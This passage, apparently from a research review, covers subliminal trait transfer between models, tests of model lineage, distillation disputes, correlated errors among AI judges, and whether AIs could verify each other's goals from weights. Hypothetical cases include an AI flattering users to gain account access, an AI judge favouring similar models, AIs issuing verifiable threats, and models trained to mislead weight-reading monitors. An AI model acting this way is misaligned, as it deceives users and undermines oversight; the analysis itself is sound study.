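A list of numbers shows only which tokens the teacher chose. Developers can also train a student on soft labels, the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues had the student generate continuations of ordinary text, removed any that mentioned animals, and then trained the student to move its probabilities toward the teacher's at each position.

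Using the same model for teacher and student no longer gave a consistent advantage. Every student in the main comparison was more likely than its control to name the teacher's favourite animal, whether or not the student and teacher shared starting weights, data order or training text. The preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, which included pairs of different sizes and from different families. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did.

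A teacher model with a preference for bears may give the word "bear" a higher probability than usual even when the text contains no animals, and any student with a compatible tokenizer can learn from that. Tang and colleagues tested this by training students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, after removing 43 tokens for animal names. Transfer within Pythia-160M fell sharply but did not disappear, while almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The researchers can't rule out that some of the remaining tokens were related to animals.

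Ordinary text can carry similar clues. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers questions on many subjects. Feng and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which teachers that preferred something such as the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions, and researchers removed the answers that mentioned it. Later work found that the remaining answers still contained subtle signs of the preference, which people and AI judges could often identify. Shared lineage matters most when the data contains no clues that an outsider could understand.

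### Absorbing a trait without identifying it

The number experiments show that some information in a model's outputs is usable mainly by closely related models. This is evidence that related models share coordinates, because the same change to the weights has similar effects in both. Hadley and Gultepe found more direct evidence when they biased teachers by adding a "cat" direction to the activations at one layer. Training on such a teacher's numbers changed the student's activations along nearly the same direction, most strongly at the same layer. Students showed no such match when their teachers had instead been given a system prompt to love cats, though these students acquired the preference at least as well.

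Unlike the tests of privileged access, these experiments don't ask the student to explain anything. Cloud and colleagues gave the number lists to AI judges and also showed a model examples in its prompt, but neither method identified the teacher's trait. A reader could easily count how often each number appears but would still need to know which animal goes with that pattern.

A reader could instead train a copy of itself on the target's outputs and examine what changed. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, using students trained on number lists. They compared each student's weights before and after training and calculated which words the change made more likely. This let them identify nearly every student's trait without access to the training data.

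A student may pick up the subject of its teacher's preference without picking up whether the teacher likes or hates it. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for some other subjects. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teachers loved it, but only 3% of the time when their teachers hated it.

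The transferred preference can also shift to something similar. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured which answers a student model became more likely to give after training on a teacher's outputs. In one case, training on outputs from a teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. The teacher and student shared a base model in every test, so even a closely related model could give a misleading answer about what the target model prefers.

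Confusing love with hate may do little harm when the trait is a favourite colour, but it could reverse a reader's conclusion about a goal. Animal preferences are also much simpler than goals. Tang and colleagues measured a preference as the probability of one word after a short sentence, whereas a goal can affect many different choices.

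## How related the leading models are to one another

An AI reading a rival's weights can't choose how closely the two models are related, as researchers could with the teacher and student in the experiments on hidden traits. Two models may be related because a laboratory built one from the other, because two developers fine-tuned the same open model, or because one developer trained on answers from another's model. Even laboratories without these connections train on much of the same web text, and most build transformers.

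These ties differ in which of the three advantages they could give a reader:

| Tie between reader and target | Shared coordinates | Shared features | Shared circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive models from one laboratory | Only if the new model starts from the old one's weights | Probably most | Probably most if the weights carry over, otherwise uncertain |
| Fine-tuned copies of one open base model | Yes, unless later training is very heavy | Most | Most |
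| Distillation from a competitor's text | No | Some of those that the text depends on | Possibly, but the student may compute the same answer differently |
| Common web data | No | Many | Perhaps similar algorithms |
| Common architecture | No | Few by itself | The same kinds of component, such as attention heads |

Coordinates depend on shared weights, so a reader would first want to know whether it and the target have a common ancestor.

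### Testing for a common ancestor

Developers don't always say where a model came from. According to *modelDNA* (2026), over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, and nobody verifies the parents that developers do list.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. It compares the hidden units in their MLP layers, each of which has its own row of input weights. For models with the same architecture, the test has five steps:

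1. In one layer, calculate the cosine similarity between every row in model A and every row in model B.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check how closely the pairing follows the order in the files, with unit 1 paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models are independent.
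5. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

where $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the unit in model B paired with unit $i$ in model A. With five units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 gives $r = 0.9$, and the pairing 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 gives $r = -0.1$. The fifth step uses Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values.

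The test works because training normally treats hidden units the same way regardless of their position in the list. If two models started from separate random weights, every pairing of their hidden units is equally likely, and so is every p-value between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.01 therefore wrongly identifies 1% of independent pairs of models as related. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order, so $r$ should be close to 1.

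Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 through about 750 billion tokens of further training.

Anyone could defeat this test by reordering a copy's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version for MLPs that have two matrices feeding the same hidden units. It pairs the two models' units twice, once using each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering the units changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. This version also works on models of different sizes. Its results aren't guaranteed to be exact p-values, but for the 141 independent pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

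Knowing who developed two models is a poor guide to whether their weights are related. Comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B gave a p-value of 0.571, which is no evidence of a common ancestor. But Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the second test identified which layers Meta had kept. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

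The test detects only inherited weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data with different starting weights and data orders, the test classified them as independent. It also doesn't count a distilled model as related to its teacher. Thakur and Khoury (2026) likewise found in *Training Leaves Traces* that a weight-based score perfectly separated descendants from independent and distilled models in their benchmarks, which used GPT-2 and simpler networks. Their result supports the view that learning from another model's outputs does not copy its coordinates.

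### Fingerprints from activations

Other tests run both models on the same text. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first trained a classifier on Llama 2 7B's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. It was about 80% accurate on fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 and about 50%, no better than guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral 7B. Mistral may represent truth just as clearly, but not along the direction the classifier learned from Llama 2.

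Their fingerprint, REEF, avoids this problem by using CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation. REEF compares two models' activations on 200 questions. Models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average similarity of 0.96 to it. Unrelated models averaged 0.24, and their scores were low even when they shared Llama's architecture.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found a much smaller gap. They used REEF on the base and instruction-trained versions of seven models, with questions from the same dataset. The two versions of the same model had an average similarity of 0.84, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.72. Part of this similarity came from the bias in CKA that Gröger and colleagues described. Correcting for the bias lowered the averages to 0.80 and 0.65, but the two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly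 more similar to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B than to its instruction-trained version.

Replacing all the weights in the seven base models with random ones lowered the average corrected similarity between the models from 0.69 to 0.46. Architecture and the shared input text can therefore produce a fair amount of similarity on their own, and training adds to it.

Other researchers have also found errors in REEF's results. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used REEF to try to identify the parents of 22 models. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 and in the top three for 21. *SELF* (2025) reports that the score depends on the input text, and that one unrelated model scored 0.68 on a set of movie reviews. Two models may therefore score high because they learned similar features, even if neither descends from the other.

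Tang, Wu and colleagues propose measuring how activations change from layer to layer instead. In their comparison of 56 models, these changes mostly followed the same pattern in descendants as in their source model, but differed between families. This suggests that models with similar activations may reach them through different computations, although the measure doesn't identify any circuits.

Outsiders can't run these tests on the strongest models because the developers keep the weights closed, so there are no public measurements of how similar those models are internally. A laboratory could compare its own successive models, but outsiders can't tell from the names whether a new model inherited weights from the last one. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that need only a suspect model's outputs, but running them requires knowing the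 order of the original model's training data, which developers are often reluctant to disclose.

### Learning from a competitor's answers

Laboratories have accused each other of creating one kind of tie in secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

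| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic used IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies to attribute the campaigns to the accused laboratories, which are its competitors. It describes this evidence but hasn't published the underlying data. It also acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate way for laboratories to make smaller versions of their own models.

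In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to hide what it was doing (Taipei Times, 2026). Yusuf Mahmood later told the same committee that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

If these accounts are accurate, some competing models share more than public web text. Text taken directly from another model may still be a small part of a student's training data. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens, equal to 0.8% of the two trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2. Long coding sessions could make the total several times larger, and a small amount of carefully chosen text can have a large effect late in training.

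Training a student model on text alone does not push it to adopt its teacher's coordinates. The student needs features that help it predict the teacher's answers, and many of these may resemble the teacher's features. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Such text could teach a student to follow similar steps, but the student may compute each step with a different circuit. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that text without understandable clues passes on little between most unrelated models.

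### Shared mistakes

Researchers can compare closed models by their answers. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so researchers look at their mistakes instead. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a question incorrectly choose the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards and estimated how much different factors add to this agreement:

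| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Added if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

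On Helm, high accuracy was linked to a much larger increase in agreement between models than having the same developer. Undisclosed ties may explain some of the agreement between different companies' models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses the other models in the comparison to estimate how often wrong answers match on each question. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate agreement, since accurate models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

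Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure agreement between models using a metric called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, the measure in the *PolyPythias* study, but also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Its baseline is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on about 65% of the answers. If these two agree on 83%, they are 18 percentage points above that baseline, out of a possible 35, so their CAPA is about 0.51.

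"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to prevent this similarity.

Newer studies find correlated errors on other tasks, but their figures need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common, so these figures probably overstate how much the models share.

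*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. Pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. An audit found that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation.

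### When a reader shares the target's blind spots

These results suggest that a related reader may miss errors it shares with the target. Suppose both models have learned, wrongly, that two drugs are safe to take together. The target has a feature that is active on combinations it treats as safe, including this one. Given examples of the feature, the reader may correctly label it "safe drug combinations" but fail to flag that one of the examples is dangerous. A reader that hadn't learned the same error could flag it.

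Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a similar problem when models judged each other's answers. Nine models judged whether free-text answers were correct, without seeing the right answer. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

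Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and especially of models from the same developer. The judges underestimated stronger models, since a judge tends to reject a correct answer that differs from its own. A reader that understands less than its target might make the same kind of error when assessing the target's reasoning.

All of this evidence is about outputs. None of these experiments asked a model to interpret another's activations or weights, so they can't show how much shared mistakes would impair that interpretation. Goel, Strüber and colleagues cite the argument that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, but the reverse need not hold, since networks in the addition experiments gave the same correct answers using different algorithms. Shared blind spots should also matter less for a probe with known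 labels than for a verbalizer or an AI agent that has to decide what its findings mean.

Adding more readers would help less if their errors are correlated. If $n$ readers make errors of similar size and every pair has an error correlation of $\rho$, averaging their judgements is as useful as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using readers from different families may not improve this much. With the correlation of about 0.65 that the study of numerical estimates found between different models, ten would be worth about 1.5.

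## From shared features to another AI's goals

Interest in whether AI models can read closely related models comes partly from forecasts about how AI systems will interact. Hubinger (2020), in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, expected the most advanced systems to be closely related. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one, and those that trained their own would imitate a method that had already worked. Hubinger thought systems this similar, perhaps with nearly the same weights, would cooperate very easily, so he considered disastrous bargaining failures between AIs relatively unlikely.

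### What verification could change

Similar architectures might make it easier for each of two AIs to verify what the other wants and whether it will keep its commitments. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers the possibility that AIs containing copies of the same modules could understand each other better than unrelated AIs could, if architectural similarity matters for transparency. Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Humans are built alike and still fight wars, and two identical AIs could want incompatible things if each wants its own user to win.

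Suppose one AI would pay up to 8 for something and another would sell it for as little as 5. Any price between 5 and 8 benefits both, but the deal can fail if the seller claims to need 9 and the buyer refuses to pay that much. An AI that could read the other's true limit would avoid this. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier work on mutually transparent computer agents mostly ignored such private information. That work showed how, when neither side has private information, transparency can resolve Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat.

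Being able to verify intentions also makes threats more effective. Suppose an AI would lose 3 units of utility by giving in to a threat and 10 if the threatened attack happened. If it thinks there's a 20% chance that the threat is serious, refusing has an expected loss of 2, so it should refuse. If it can read the other AI's weights and confirm that the attack would follow a refusal, it would lose 10 by refusing, so it should give in. Other AIs, or their owners, would then have more reason to make such threats.

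Two unrelated AIs might benefit from shared lineage if they both trust a third. In Leskelä's example, A trusts B because they share many modules, and B trusts C because they share a history, so A and C can verify their agreements through B. But if each check is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

### The comparison with brain scans

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a 2023 post, gives reasons to doubt that AIs could cooperate by reading each other's source code. It compares this to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans, and argues that the approach would require much better interpretability tools. The post also questions whether similar training would give AIs similar aims, since humans are even more alike in this respect and often fail to coordinate.

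The comparison is a good argument that a shared architecture isn't enough to reveal another AI's goals. Two people have the same kinds of brain cell, the same broad anatomy and a common evolutionary history, but neither can find the other's intentions in a brain scan. Leskelä adds that humans evolved to cooperate socially, so they may be better at showing that they're honest than independently trained AIs would be.

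The comparison with people is weaker in two respects. An AI with a copy of another's weights can record every activation exactly, change one of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a brain scan. Also, two people are most like two models with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The evidence of easier reading is strongest for fine-tuned copies of one base model, which have no human equivalent.

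The 2023 post concedes that an AI might copy another and run it to see what it does in various scenarios. For example, a reader could put the copy in a situation where it would gain by betraying its partner. This test doesn't require the models to be related, so it reduces the value of shared lineage. But it covers only the scenarios the reader thinks of, and the copy might recognise a test and behave differently.

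By reading the weights, the reader also verifies only the file it received. It still has to confirm that its rival is running that file and won't replace it later. Leskelä notes that even an AI that rebuilt itself to be easy to read could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand. None of these problems depends on how similar the two models are.

### Directions tied to conduct in five model families

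To read another AI's goals, an AI needs to find what makes it refuse, flatter or deceive, not just its features for topics like French or prostate cancer. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) tested whether some directions related to behaviour recur in instruction-trained models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma.

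They defined each direction by a contrast between two sets of prompts. For refusal, they subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. To compare directions between models of different widths, they described each direction by its similarity to a set of 300 "anchor" prompts, much as relative representations do:

$$u = \hat{A}\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $v$ is the direction. Each row of $\hat{A}$ is the model's activation for one anchor, minus the average over all anchors and then rescaled to length one. The description $u$ has 300 numbers for every model.

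The French example shows why this works. We can use the French statement and the English question as the anchors and ignore the subtraction of the average. In the target, the French direction is (1, 0) and the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its similarities to them are 1 and 0. In the reader, the quarter turn changes the direction to (0, 1) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the similarities are still 1 and 0.

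Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Gemma's similarity to the other four averaged only 0.19. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model where the directions were most similar across families. This probably raised the figures somewhat, although similarity changed little across a broad range of middle layers.

They also trained probes on four of the families and applied them to the fifth. These are some of the AUROC scores:

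| Direction | Contrast | Average for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples from one test | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | Toxic comments and news articles | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative sentences | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion | Angry and joyful messages | 0.77 | 0.59 |

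Developer and lineage don't explain this pattern, since all five families come from different developers. The pattern also doesn't match the results of the screening test for the Universal Activation Bus, which rejected a Mistral model and a Phi model as well as a Gemma model. So whether two families appear to match depends partly on the method.

The contrasts measure less than the names of the directions imply. Kim and Han recorded each activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, so their refusal probe detects whether a request is harmful. A model can recognise a harmful request and still comply. The perfect score for toxicity could come from recognising news articles, as in the earlier tests of translated probes.

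Steering is better evidence that the models use these directions. Kim and Han averaged the descriptions $u$ from four families into one description $c$, then computed $\hat{A}^\top c$ with Mistral's own anchor activations to get a direction for Mistral. They needed no examples of Mistral refusing. Mistral's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher under the strongest push toward refusal than under the strongest push against it on prompts like those used to find the direction, and 43 and 46 points higher on two other test sets. Random directions had little effect. Steering also shifted sentiment and emotion as intended, but its effect on bias was erratic, even with a direction taken from Mistral itself.

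Kim and Han didn't score how steering affected sycophancy, and other evidence on it is mixed. Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction that tracks giving in when a user pushes back, and found no usable one in either model. It also found that behaviour under pushback varied sixfold across model families, and suggests that "sycophancy" covers several distinct behaviours. If so, a direction found in the reader might correspond to a different one of these behaviours in the target.

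Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports, from eight models in two families, that such a direction appears as models get larger. A reader could therefore miss it by looking in a small relative of the target, which takes less compute to study.

A direction can reliably steer a model's behaviour without being the model's goal. Suppose two models flatter their users, one because training rewarded it for pleasing people and the other because it wants users to give it more access to their accounts. Both might have the same sycophancy direction, and strengthening it would make both more flattering. Someone who studied only that direction wouldn't learn that the second model would stop flattering users once it had the access.

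### The same attention heads in three misaligned copies

Training a model on one kind of harmful example can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, resembles a general disposition more than a secret word or a favourite animal does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for emergent misalignment in independently fine-tuned models, and used directions from one model to suppress the behaviour in another.

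Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. In each copy, they found a misalignment direction by comparing activations for misaligned and aligned answers to the same 50 questions.

They then looked for the attention heads that push activations along this direction. They copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the original's activation moved toward the direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five in all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head appearing on all three lists would be less than one in a thousand.

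To find out whether the heads mattered for behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while the copy wrote its answers. As a comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers:

| Copy fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After resetting the top five heads | After resetting random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
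| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. Each figure comes from only nine questions with 16 answers each, but all three copies gave fewer misaligned answers after their top heads were reset than after any of ten random sets of heads were reset.

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir measured each copy's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one as the difference in average log-probability per token. For the finance copy, this preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 when they replaced the three heads' outputs with the original model's, and rose to −0.037 when they used the medical copy's outputs instead. The medical copy's heads restored 0.070 of the lost 0.120, or about 58%. When they calculated recovery question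 by question, the average ranged from 59% to 119% across the six possible transfers.

A reader that had studied one of these copies would know which heads to examine in the others. This knowledge would not carry over directly to a model with the same architecture but different random starting weights, because the order of its heads would be arbitrary. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test such a model or one from another family. Their three copies shared a training recipe and a random seed for the optimizer. They conclude only that the heads have similar effects, not that they perform identical computations.

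The most direct attempts to recover a model's goal are audits in which some researchers plant a goal and others look for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) had teams search for a planted objective. In a later audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' AI agents relied on natural language autoencoders made from copies of the target model. No matching test used a reader made from an unrelated model.

### When goals form late in training

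If goals form mostly during fine-tuning, related models would seem to have a large advantage in reading each other's goals. Suppose two rival companies each fine-tune a copy of one base model to negotiate for them. The two AIs learned language, facts about the world and how bargaining works before their training diverged, so the difference in their goals must come from a comparatively small set of later changes. A rank-32 LoRA addition, the kind Haseeb and Tahir used, changes a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix using 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as the matrix contains.

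The reader can't isolate these changes by subtracting its own weights from the target's, because the result also includes its own fine-tuning:

$$W_{\text{target}} - W_{\text{reader}} = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}$$

If the reader was trained to avoid risks and the target to take them, the difference between their weights contains both changes. A reader that also has the base model's weights can subtract those from the target's weights instead and get $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ alone.

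However, a model reading another's weights needs to understand the small part that differs, and sharing everything else doesn't reveal what is in it. The base model can bluff, compromise and carry out a threat. Fine-tuning might make one copy bluff and the other compromise, and even a perfect understanding of the base model would give the reader no more reason to expect one than the other. The reader could also wrongly assume that the target shares its goals because the two models are so alike.

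A small change can also be hard to interpret. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained could identify a hidden behaviour but never its trigger. This limitation matters for threats, which appear only under certain conditions. Narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in activations, but these mostly disappeared when researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, and a company training a negotiator would probably use varied data.

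Still, the base model has some effect on what fine-tuning does. Haseeb and Tahir's three copies learned from different subjects but came to rely on some of the same heads, which suggests that the base model makes certain changes easier than others. A reader that had itself fine-tuned many copies of the base model could learn which changes usually go with which goals. A reader from another family could gain the same advantage only by obtaining that base model and repeating the work.

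The size of the advantage depends on how late goals form and how much training follows the split. Some tendencies may come from pretraining. If so, related models would share them, and a reader could learn about the target by studying itself. If companies train their copies heavily after the split, the reader's tools may stop working, as the natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5 stopped working on Qwen2.5-Coder.

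These conclusions are inferred from experiments on features, planted secrets and simple dispositions. No published experiment appears to have tested how well one AI can verify a rival's goals from its weights while varying how closely the two are related. The experiments above also mostly used targets that weren't trying to hide anything, but a rival's owner could train it to mislead any AI that reads its weights.

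Goals are harder to verify than the secret words and topics in these experiments. A reader can confirm that a model's secret word is "moon" by finding it once, but to trust a rival's promise, it must also rule out any other goal that would lead the rival to break that promise. A closely related model may find a suspicious change sooner, but its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists, especially if it shares the target's blind spots.
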